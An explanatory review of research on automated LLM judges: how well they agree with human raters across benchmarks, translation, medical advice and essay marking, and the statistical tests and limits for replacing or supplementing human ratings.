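*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. The study's version of MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs with human verdicts. JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The results for six of the judges follow.

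| Judge | MT-Bench: raw agreement | MT-Bench: kappa | JudgeBench: raw agreement | JudgeBench: kappa | RewardBench: raw agreement | RewardBench: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 95.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 79.1% | 0.55 | 92.1% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 | 89.2% | 0.77 |
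| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 86.8% | 0.72 | 92.0% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 0.37 | 90.1% | 0.80 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement is 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to kappa's correction for chance. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

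The gap is too big for that explanation. If two labels are evenly split, chance agreement is 50% and a raw agreement of $a$ corresponds to

$$\kappa = \frac{a - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2a - 1$$

so 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. With three labels in equal use (A, B and tie), chance agreement is only a third and 85% gives 0.78. Neither is close to 0.5.

Most of the difference probably comes from ties. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on pairs where the human picked a winner. They don't say which pairs kappa covers, but it probably includes ties, because their appendix lists A, B and tie as MT-Bench's labels. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench, always have a right answer, which allows a rough check. The formula $2a-1$ comes within about 0.04 of every kappa on RewardBench and within 0.09 on JudgeBench, but on MT-Bench it is too high by 0.19 to 0.25 for all 21 judges.

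An invented set of 100 pairs shows how this can happen. People call 20 pairs ties, and the judge never calls a tie.

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Human: B | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| Human: tie | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On the 80 pairs where the human picked a winner, the judge picks the same one 68 times, or 85%, with a kappa of 0.70. Over all 100 pairs, raw agreement is 68%, chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, and kappa is 0.28/0.60, or 0.47. In this example, the correction for chance accounts for 15 points of the 38-point gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.47, and the ties account for the other 23. The 68% is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties.

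A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench seems mainly to reflect judges picking winners where people see ties, though Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa is still sound, and 85% does sound better than it is. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), twelve LLM judges also chose ties far less often than people did. A team of 15 annotators compared 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They called 95% of pairs ties on safety, 72% on truthfulness and 14% on overall quality. On safety in Yoruba, three of the judges almost always picked a winner, and their verdicts matched the annotators' only 6% of the time. Averaged over all languages and criteria, only the best judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68.8%) beat a baseline that always gave the most common human label (66.0%).

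The annotators may be partly to blame. They rated 95% of French pairs as ties on naturalness but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs, even though the questions were translations of each other. Real differences between the answers could explain part of that gap, but it seems more likely that the French and Hindi annotators had different ideas of what counts as a tie, and a judge can't infer which one an annotator used.

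The effect of a missed tie depends on how the judge is used. When a developer compares two chatbots over thousands of questions, arbitrary choices between equally good answers mostly cancel out, unless the judge is biased, for example towards longer answers. In training, a confident preference between two equally good answers pushes the model being trained towards whatever distinguishes the preferred one.

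Kappa can also make an accurate judge look no better than chance. RewardBench's usual loading program puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. A judge that is right on 95% of pairs picks A on 95% of them, and its expected chance agreement with labels that are always A is also 95%, so its kappa is exactly 0. Norman and colleagues expected near-zero kappas on RewardBench for this reason. After they shuffled the order of the answers, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

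### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises from seventeenth to fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro is first or second on all three benchmarks, but a developer looking for a cheaper judge would make quite different choices depending on which benchmark they used.

MT-Bench barely distinguishes between the judges. Their raw agreement runs from 79% to 85%, and Llama in fifth place is less than a point above Claude Haiku 4.5 in fifteenth. Even if all 2,391 pairs counted and were independent, the sampling error on each figure would be about 0.7 points. Human disagreement also limits how high a judge can score. If two people agree on 81% of pairs, then by the simple formula for rater noise given earlier, even a perfect evaluator would match one of them on only about 89%.

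On JudgeBench, the same judges range from 65% to 96%. In Norman and colleagues' results, two years of progress across three generations of OpenAI models barely changes kappa on MT-Bench but clearly raises it on JudgeBench. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, and 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

JudgeBench's labels are based on whether an answer is correct, not on human preference, and a judge that can't solve a hard problem often can't tell which solution is right. Llama seems to predict human preferences about as well as the newest models do, but to be much worse at checking mathematics and code. Similarly, J1's training improved its correctness score by seven points but barely improved its preference score.

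The size of the spread may also depend on how the models were run. To keep the comparison even, Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in most models that have it. Reasoning is most useful for problems like JudgeBench's, so GPT-5.4 might do considerably better with it switched on.

They recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of preference and one of correctness. This would show that a judge like Llama 3.3 is unsuitable for marking proofs before anyone used it for that. It would be less help to someone choosing a judge for essays, because the preference benchmark can't distinguish between the candidates and the correctness benchmark measures something else.

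### Ranking systems and scoring segments

Translation researchers test evaluators at two levels. At the system level, they average an evaluator's scores for each translation system over a test set and check whether the averages rank the systems in the same order as human ratings do. At the segment level, they compare the evaluator's scores with human ratings of individual segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models did well at the system level, but baseline metrics that use reference texts outperformed them at the segment level.

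Averaging explains how an evaluator can be good at the first job and poor at the second. Suppose one system's translations are better by $d$ points and the evaluator's score for each segment has a random error with standard deviation $s$. With $n$ segments, the chance that the averages put the two systems in the right order is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a difference of 2 points and an error of 20, one segment gives the right order 53% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. A thousand segments give it 99% of the time. The evaluator hasn't become any more accurate on a single segment. Its errors have cancelled out.

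An evaluator's errors on individual segments cancel out only if they are as likely to favour one system as the other. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as one towards a system whose wording resembles the references. In an invented example, system A is better than system B by 2 points on average over 1,000 segments. One evaluator is noisy but unbiased. Another is more precise but scores A 3 points too low on every segment, so it wrongly ranks B first.

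| | Noisy but fair | Precise but biased |
|---|---|---|
| Random error per score | 20 points | 10 points |
| Right on a segment where A is 10 points better | 64% | 69% |
| Right on a segment where B is 10 points better | 64% | 82% |
| Ranks the two systems correctly | 99% | 1% |

The precise evaluator does better at the segment level but worse at the system level. Something similar may explain the WMT25 result, though other explanations are possible. Metrics such as COMET and MetricX are trained on earlier WMT ratings, so baselines of that kind would already be fitted to how WMT's raters score segments. Human ratings of single segments are also noisy, as Freitag and colleagues found with two pools of professionals, and this noise lowers every evaluator's segment-level result.

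A company choosing between two translation systems needs only system-level scores, but training needs scores for single texts, where the language models did worse. Averaging over many training steps removes some random error, but it slows learning and does not remove consistent bias. Lavie and colleagues also found that evaluators are still poor at marking exactly which words are wrong, and that no type of evaluator performed well across the full range of languages.

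### Medical advice in Rwanda

Williams and colleagues judged automated evaluators of medical advice by whether their ratings differed little, on average, from human ratings. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions of the kind they would ask a clinician, and local clinicians and five language models answered them. Six general practitioners from Butaro District Hospital, with three to five years' experience, then rated 524 question–answer pairs from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. They worked in two groups of three. Two members of each group rated the answers independently, and the third led a discussion whenever their scores differed by more than one point.

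Five LLM judges received the same rubric with four examples of human scores. For each criterion, the researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria on which it was equivalent | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 | Mixed |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed |
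| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Harsher on 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | More lenient on 8 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed |

Even for answers in Kinyarwanda, Claude, the most expensive judge, cost only a seventy-fifth of the clinicians' fee.

A judge that scores every answer half a point too low fails the equivalence test, even though it ranks the answers exactly as the clinicians do. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a judge passes if it scores half the answers a point too high and the other half a point too low. Agreement on individual answers was low even between two clinicians, whose quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.32. The average between a judge and a clinician was 0.22. Williams and colleagues didn't run the equivalence test on individual clinicians, so it is unknown how many of the 11 criteria a seventh doctor from the same hospital would have passed.

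All five judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians marked some answers down, so the judges' scores on this criterion provided almost no information. Most judges were also too lenient about irrelevant material, though they were better at noticing missing information. A single "completeness" criterion would not have revealed this difference.

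The clinicians' odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great when a fellow clinician had written the answer. Those answers may have been better suited to Rwanda, or the clinicians may have preferred a familiar style. Either way, as Williams and colleagues suggest, some of the disagreement between judge and clinician may not be the judge's mistake.

The prompt contained no Rwandan treatment guidelines or facts about local disease, and including them might have narrowed the gap. Four of the five judges' scores were further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda than in English, with the largest difference for MedGemma (0.24 points). GPT-OSS's scores were 0.13 points closer in Kinyarwanda. These comparisons are rough because there were only 108 pairs in Kinyarwanda.

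These results look poor compared with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But HealthBench used yes-or-no verdicts and a different standard of success, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Another clinical study, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, reports much closer agreement, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of how closely scores match in size as well as order) of 0.82 between OpenAI's o3-mini and human evaluators and a median difference of zero. Its texts were summaries of clinical records, and a judge given the record can check a summary without knowing anything about the local hospital.

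### University essays

Essay marking is a hard test for automated evaluators because a good essay can take many forms and the marks have consequences. *AI in University Assessment*, a report by the Cambridge-led project OpRaise, compares AI marks with the official marks for 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 students, who submitted them for real assessments at three British universities between 2022 and 2025. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

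| University | Same degree class | Average difference (marks out of 100) | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Degree class means First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third or Fail. Most classes are ten marks wide, so a difference of five marks will often move an essay into another class. Cambridge and Nottingham have the same average difference in marks, but their percentages for degree class are ten points apart, presumably because their essays lie at different distances from the boundaries. Students care about the percentage, but it depends on the distribution of marks as well as on the marker.

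OpRaise describes the Cambridge kappa as close to what two human markers would achieve, and the other two as lower. Each essay had only one official mark, already checked by the university, so the researchers couldn't measure human agreement on the same essays. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference between universities comes from the models and how much from the marking.

The models also pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they gave several points less to an essay that a human marked 75, and several points more to one marked 50. OpRaise calls this a central tendency bias and warns that the marks are least accurate for the best and worst work. In a University of Cambridge news item (2026), Deborah Talmi, who leads the project, said that relying heavily on such marking "underestimates brilliance".

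Part of this pattern would appear even with a second human marker. Let $h$ be the official mark, $\bar{h}$ the average official mark and $\bar{m}$ the second marker's average. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two markers and $c$ the second marker's spread divided by the first's. If the relation is roughly a straight line, then the second marker's expected mark is

$$\bar{m} + \rho\, c\,(h - \bar{h})$$

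If two markers both average 60, and their marks have a correlation of 0.6 and equal spread ($c = 1$), an essay that the first marker gave 75 gets 60 + 0.6 × 15 = 69 from the second on average, six marks lower. This happens because essays with very high marks from the first marker include more than their share of those the first marker happened to overrate, not because the second marker avoids high marks.

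The spread of the marks is better evidence that the models really are cautious. If $c$ falls to 0.7, the expected mark for the same essay drops from 69 to about 66. OpRaise's measure of spread, where 1 means as wide as the human marks, ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Some prompts gave the models the expected distribution of marks or warned them about bunching, but the marks still bunched.

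The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider vocabulary, though these features had almost no relation to the human marks. The effects were small, but students could use them to raise their marks without learning any psychology.

An evaluator can also match human overall marks while disagreeing on individual criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* describes another study, co-written by William Kay of Cardiff University, in which AI and human markers gave fairly close overall marks on average but differed considerably on individual criteria. High marks on one criterion offset low marks on another, much as errors on single segments cancel out in a system's average.

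### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is one of the few benchmarks to compare an automated grader with experienced professionals judging work in their own occupations. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and require producing legal briefs, spreadsheets, slide decks and other work products. The experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built a grader to predict their verdicts. The grader agreed with an expert on 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 71%.

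Noise in the experts' ratings makes the five-point gap between the grader and the experts look smaller than it is. If experts err independently and ties are excluded, 71% agreement between experts means that each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such an expert on 66% of comparisons is right about 75% of the time, so the real gap would be closer to eight points. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and did not treat it as a replacement for the experts.

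### Judges that agree with one another

In several of these studies, the judges agreed with each other much better than with people.

| Study | Judges with each other | Judges with people | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues, best five judges | 0.46 | 0.28 | Cohen's kappa |
| Williams and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.22 | Weighted kappa |
| OpRaise | Above 0.74 | 0.33 to 0.61 (combined marks) | Weighted kappa |

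In Mikhailov and colleagues' data, the models tend to be wrong together, so agreement among several of them would give a developer with no human ratings only weak evidence that they are right. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the annotator, another also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with 38% over all comparisons. All five gave the same verdict against the annotator on 8.9% of comparisons. If each judge had erred independently 38% of the time, all five would have been wrong on about 0.8% of comparisons, and would have given the same wrong verdict on even fewer.

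Some of those 8.9% may be labeling errors rather than the judges' mistakes. Each pair had one annotator and one round of review, so some labels are surely wrong, and a wrong label makes all five judges look wrong at once. In 57% of these cases the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie, so some of the disagreement may be over what counts as a tie. The study can't separate judge errors from label errors because it has no second independent verdict on each pair.

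The judges' written explanations don't help much either. When a judge disagreed with the annotator, people who read only the judge's explanation correctly identified the judge's verdict 87% of the time. The explanations were clear and matched the verdicts, so a developer who checked a sample for coherence would accept most of the explanations for disputed verdicts.

Shared errors also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the best five judges was no better than the best judge alone. In Williams and colleagues' Rwanda study, an equal-weight average of the five judges was equivalent to the clinicians on only one criterion. With weights chosen to fit the clinicians' scores, a panel was equivalent on five criteria, one more than Claude alone. But Williams and colleagues chose the weights on the same ratings they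 used for the test, so the panel would probably do worse on new answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got a larger benefit from averaging three models' ratings of short sentences. Averaging helps when a harsh judge offsets a lenient one, but it can't help on the demographic bias criterion if every judge gives full marks.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in their texts, raters, evaluators and statistics, so comparing them can suggest why their results differ but can't isolate a cause. Norman and colleagues come closest to isolating one because they ran the same 21 judges on every benchmark. The best judges match the correct label on about 96% of JudgeBench pairs and the human verdict on 85% of untied MT-Bench pairs. JudgeBench's problems are harder for a judge, but its labels don't depend on who rated the answers. On MT-Bench, another rater might have preferred the other answer,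 which even a very capable judge can't foresee.

The spread of quality can move a result just as far. Suppose a judge is right on 98% of pairs with an obvious winner and on 65% of close ones. On a set with 60% obvious pairs, it scores

$$0.6 \times 0.98 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.85$$

and on a set of close pairs only, 65%. MT-Bench included LLaMA-13B, so it had plenty of obvious pairs. The experts in GDPval compared professionals' work with that of some of the best models of 2025, which probably left fewer of them, and their lower agreement with each other fits that. Eight answers from one policy to one prompt are likely to be closer still.

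Expert raters notice flaws that other raters miss, so the same evaluator can agree less with experts than with non-experts. For example, a graduate student and a language model may both like a fluent legal brief that a lawyer rejects because it cites the wrong kind of authority.

Experts know things that aren't in the text. A clinician in Butaro knows which drugs a rural health post is likely to have, and a lecturer knows what the course covered and which arguments students usually repeat from the slides. A developer can put some of this knowledge into the prompt. Williams and colleagues expect this to help, but how much is uncertain. OpRaise's fullest prompts included the marking rubric and the expected distribution of marks, yet even with the best prompt for each model, agreement on degree class varied from 35% to 63% between universities. OpRaise therefore advises each university to test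 a system on its own assignments before using it, whatever results others have reported.

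## Statistical tests and limits for replacing human ratings

A university that follows OpRaise's advice and tests a marking system on its own essays still has to decide what result is good enough. Kappa has no agreed pass mark, so a kappa of 0.5 doesn't settle this. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether an evaluator may replace a human rater. They have also worked out how far an evaluator can reduce the number of human ratings needed. The reduction can be very small even for an evaluator that passes a replacement test.

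### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out each rater in turn and checks, item by item, whether that rater or the evaluator is closer to the remaining raters. For verdicts such as "good" and "bad", closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict. For scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.

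Let $\rho_f$ be the share of items on which the evaluator is at least as close as the rater left out, and $\rho_h$ the share on which the rater is at least as close as the evaluator. Ties count towards both. The evaluator beats that rater if a paired t-test rejects the hypothesis

$$\rho_f \le \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the evaluator's lower cost, so it can win even if it is slightly worse than the person. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, whose time costs less.

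In this invented example, three raters scored 100 essays from 1 to 5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the evaluator if its true disadvantage were exactly $\varepsilon$.

| Rater left out | Evaluator closer | Rater closer | Equally close | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 55 | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 55 | below 0.001 | 0.014 |
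| C | 15 | 30 | 55 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

For rater A, $\rho_f$ is 0.75 and $\rho_h$ is 0.80. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.067, so it is 2.2 standard errors below an allowed gap of 0.2.

Testing against several raters gives the evaluator several chances to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all declared wins to 5%. With three raters, it compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. It finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then counts that comparison and all those with smaller p-values as wins. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the evaluator beats A and B, so it passes the final requirement of beating at least half the raters. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it beats nobody, because its smallest p-value, 0.014, is above the threshold of 0.009.

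The same ratings can therefore lead to opposite decisions depending on $\varepsilon$, and Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to justify the value they choose. An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Given enough items, an evaluator would pass even if it were closer on only 15% of them and experts were closer on 30%.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. When the models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, they all passed on sensitivity, but they all failed on four of the other nine aspects. No model passed on MT-Bench with a basic prompt, but its pairs had only about two expert verdicts each, so leaving one expert out usually left a single person's verdict as the standard.

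Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible evaluator by this test's standard is one that always reproduces the raters' majority vote (or their average, for scores). As with raw agreement, an evaluator therefore does better if it shares the raters' mistakes. A researcher could also help an evaluator pass by choosing weak raters. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the raters agree, and using more items and an $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 if agreement is poor. They also describe a variant for developers who can afford only a few hours of an expert's time, which compares the evaluator and several non-experts with one expert.

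### Replacing one rating in a panel

The alternative annotator test treats each rater separately, so it needs a small group of people who all label the same items. Many datasets don't have such a group. In HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, each pair has only a few ratings, which came from a pool of thousands of people. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected didn't meet the requirement. Their AltRA-Test requires at least three ratings per item but not the raters' identities.

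It uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Each round draws a new set of items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings for each item. The program computes Krippendorff's alpha for these all-human panels, replaces one rating in each panel with the evaluator's, and computes alpha again. With $R_h$ for the human panels and $R_m$ for the mixed ones, the result of a round is

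$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

The last term allows disagreement to grow by up to a tenth. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panels' alpha may drop to 0.56. Two of the three pairs of ratings in a mixed panel involve the evaluator, so a drop to 0.56 corresponds to an alpha of about 0.54 between the evaluator and a person. The evaluator passes if at least 95% of the rounds give a result above zero.

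Omar and colleagues simulated raters and evaluators whose accuracy they controlled. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of evaluators that were more accurate than the human raters and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the better ones. In real datasets, evaluators that passed with 300 items often passed with about 100.

They then tested 18 models on datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each model, they passed in 47%, but 35% is the safer figure because choosing the best of up to five prompts afterwards gives a model several chances to pass. The task mattered more than the model. Every text model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a persuasion dataset, where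 the best one reduced alpha from 0.31 to 0.18. Strong human agreement didn't guarantee a pass. On a dataset about loneliness, even the best model reduced alpha from 0.90 to 0.61 when it replaced one rating in three.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree, because there is little agreement to lose and the test allows a large loss. In the simulations, an evaluator that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. In their data, alpha was mostly below that level for preferences between generated images, videos and voices, and reached 0.28 for preferences between chatbot answers.

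The AltRA-Test compares the evaluator with a typical member of the pool, so an evaluator can also pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of them passed. Like the older test, the AltRA-Test can't detect errors that the evaluator shares with the raters. Both tests also take one verdict per rater, so neither handles rating indeterminacy, where a rater finds more than one verdict reasonable.

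### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

Suppose a judge passes 78% of a model's 10,000 answers, and a developer wants to know what share people would pass. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 88% agreement with people can be up to 12 points too generous or too harsh, so the true share could be anywhere from 66% to 90%. The bias can also differ between models, so the judge may rank them incorrectly. In an extreme case, a weak model supplies the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions. Models that correctly answer every question the weak model does then lose a point for each additional correct answer, which exactly reverses their ranking.

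Prediction-powered inference measures the bias and removes it. People rate a small random sample, the judge rates the same texts, and the average difference corrects the judge's result on the large set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to compute valid confidence intervals this way without any assumptions about how the judge works. For $N$ texts that only the judge rated and $n$ texts that people rated too, with $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's verdict and $s$ for the human one (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the estimate is

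$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Say people rate another 200 answers from the same source, with these results:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 134 | 6 |
| Human: fail | 18 | 42 |

The judge passes 76% of them and people pass 70%, so the judge is six points too generous. The corrected estimate is 78 − 6 = 72%. Its uncertainty comes from both samples. Judge and people disagree on 24 of the 200, or 12%, and the standard error is

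$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.12 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 0.024$$

The human ratings alone would give 70% with a standard error of 0.032. The correction narrows the 95% interval from 64–76% to 67–77%. Getting the same precision without a judge would take about 350 human ratings, so the judge saves about 150.

At the prices in Williams and colleagues' Rwanda study, 150 human ratings cost about $1,400, while judging 10,200 answers with the study's most expensive model costs about $1,200. The developer would do better to judge only 2,000 answers beyond the 200 that humans rated. This cuts the cost of judging to about $260 and raises the standard error only to 0.026, because nearly all of the error comes from the 200 human ratings.

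One refinement is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. In this example, the best weight on the corrected estimate is about 0.74, which gives 71.5% with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, about as precise as 390 human ratings would be. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the human average alone, even if the judge is useless.

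*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate. In its simplest form, the idea is to use those rates to work back from the judge's overall pass rate to the share of good answers, $\theta$. In the example, the judge passes 95.7% of the answers that people pass and 30% of those that people fail. If it passes 78% overall, then $0.957\,\theta + 0.30\,(1-\theta) = 0.78$, so $\theta$ is about 73%. This version could still work on a set with a different mix of good and bad answers, provided the judge's two rates stayed the same.

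### Why a judge seldom doubles the data

In the example, 200 ratings do the work of 390 at most. Dorner and colleagues proved that for a large class of cases the gain can't exceed a factor of two. Let $b$ be the share of the model's answers that people pass, and $a$ the share of answers on which judge and people agree. If

$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

then no unbiased method, meaning one that gives the right result on average, can make $n$ human ratings worth more than $2n$. More verdicts from the judge don't help. The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, random sampling and a method that uses only the verdicts, ignoring what the texts contain.

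The proof has two parts. One concerns what a judge can contribute at all. Human verdicts vary from answer to answer, and the judge's verdicts predict some of that variation. With unlimited judge verdicts, the developer can remove the predictable part, a share $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's and the human verdicts. Only human ratings can reduce the rest. The ratings therefore become worth at most

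$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as much, and Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method does better.

The other part shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half under the stated condition. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on at most 90. The judge then makes at least ten errors. In the best case, it fails all ten bad answers and also ten good ones, so a "fail" from this judge is right only half the time. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human rating counts as 1.8 ratings. If the judge misses some of the bad answers, the gain is smaller. In general, the best case under this condition gives a factor of $2b$, which approaches two only for models that almost never fail.

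The condition $a \le b$ holds when a developer's new model does its task at least as well as the judge can assess it. It doesn't hold in the example with 10,000 answers, where agreement is 88% and the model's score is 70%, so a larger gain was possible there in principle. But $\rho^2$ happens to be 0.497, so the limit for that judge is still 1.99.

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, for instance when the judge has a reliable reference text or a developer has enough human ratings to train a specialised evaluator. It also doesn't apply when a strong model judges a weak one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four. Sampling different kinds of text separately can also avoid this limit, though Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely helped much with the newest models.

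In their experiments on real data, the factor mostly stayed below two, even where the theorem allowed more. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the best possible factor came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the only exception with right-or-wrong verdicts was Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model than its judges. Letting the judge express its uncertainty as a probability helped a little. These models are now old, and better judges will do better on the same texts. But the theorem still holds, and the newest models still have to be judged by models that are no more capable.

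For fuzzy tasks, human disagreement may be a tighter limit than the theorem. Take pairwise comparisons in which each side wins half the time. Here $\rho = 2a - 1$, and the most that each human verdict can be worth follows from the judge's agreement with one rater:

| Judge agrees with one rater on | Each human verdict counts as at most |
|---|---|
| 66% | 1.1 |
| 75% | 1.3 |
| 85% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 5.3 |

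By this estimate, GDPval's grader, at 66% agreement, would have saved OpenAI only about a tenth of the expert verdicts. A better grader wouldn't have helped much more. Because the experts' verdicts are noisy, even a perfect grader would match one of them on only about 82% of comparisons, which puts the limit at 1.7. The method has to learn the grader's bias from those noisy verdicts, so it can't take advantage of a perfect grader. Collecting several verdicts on each pair reduces the noise, but it uses up the ratings the developer was trying to save.

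### Choosing which texts people rate

Developers usually pick the texts for human rating at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful way to choose them when the goal is to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. First, the judge and several other models score every text, which costs little. The method computes the average correlation between the judge's scores and those of the other models. It then draws 20 random subsets of the size the developer can afford to have rated, and keeps the one whose average correlation is closest to that of the full set. People rate only this subset.

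Unell and colleagues tried this with five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, covering stories, news summaries and medical texts, with 5 to 50 texts for people to rate. On average, the error in the estimated correlation was 18.7% smaller than with random selection, and the same accuracy required 32.5% fewer human ratings. On one medical dataset, 25 ratings gave the same accuracy as 50 with random selection, which would save $1,041.67 if an expert charged $500 an hour and took five minutes per text.

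A developer who uses the method once may see no benefit, because it beat random selection in only 53.8% of single trials. Its average error over 40 trials was lower than that of random selection in 83.8% of comparisons, since a small advantage shows up more reliably in an average. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with 50 texts, the method beat random selection in only about half of single trials.

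The method works only if a subset that misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models also tends to misrepresent its agreement with people. This may not hold, because judges share errors that people don't make, and Unell and colleagues report that their method did worse than random selection on some datasets. They also accept a biased estimate in exchange for a smaller typical error. Developers who want to use prediction-powered inference should still sample at random, because its confidence intervals depend on it.

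### Texts that differ from the sample

All of these results hold only for texts like the ones that people rated. Suppose the developer from the example updates the model, and the judge again passes 78% of its answers. If people would now pass 66%, the judge's pass rate is 12 points too high, up from six before the update. Subtracting the old six points still gives 72%, with the same interval of 67–77%, which doesn't contain the true value of 66%. The developer couldn't detect this change from the judge's verdicts. An evaluator that passed a replacement test on the old answers might also fail it on the new ones.

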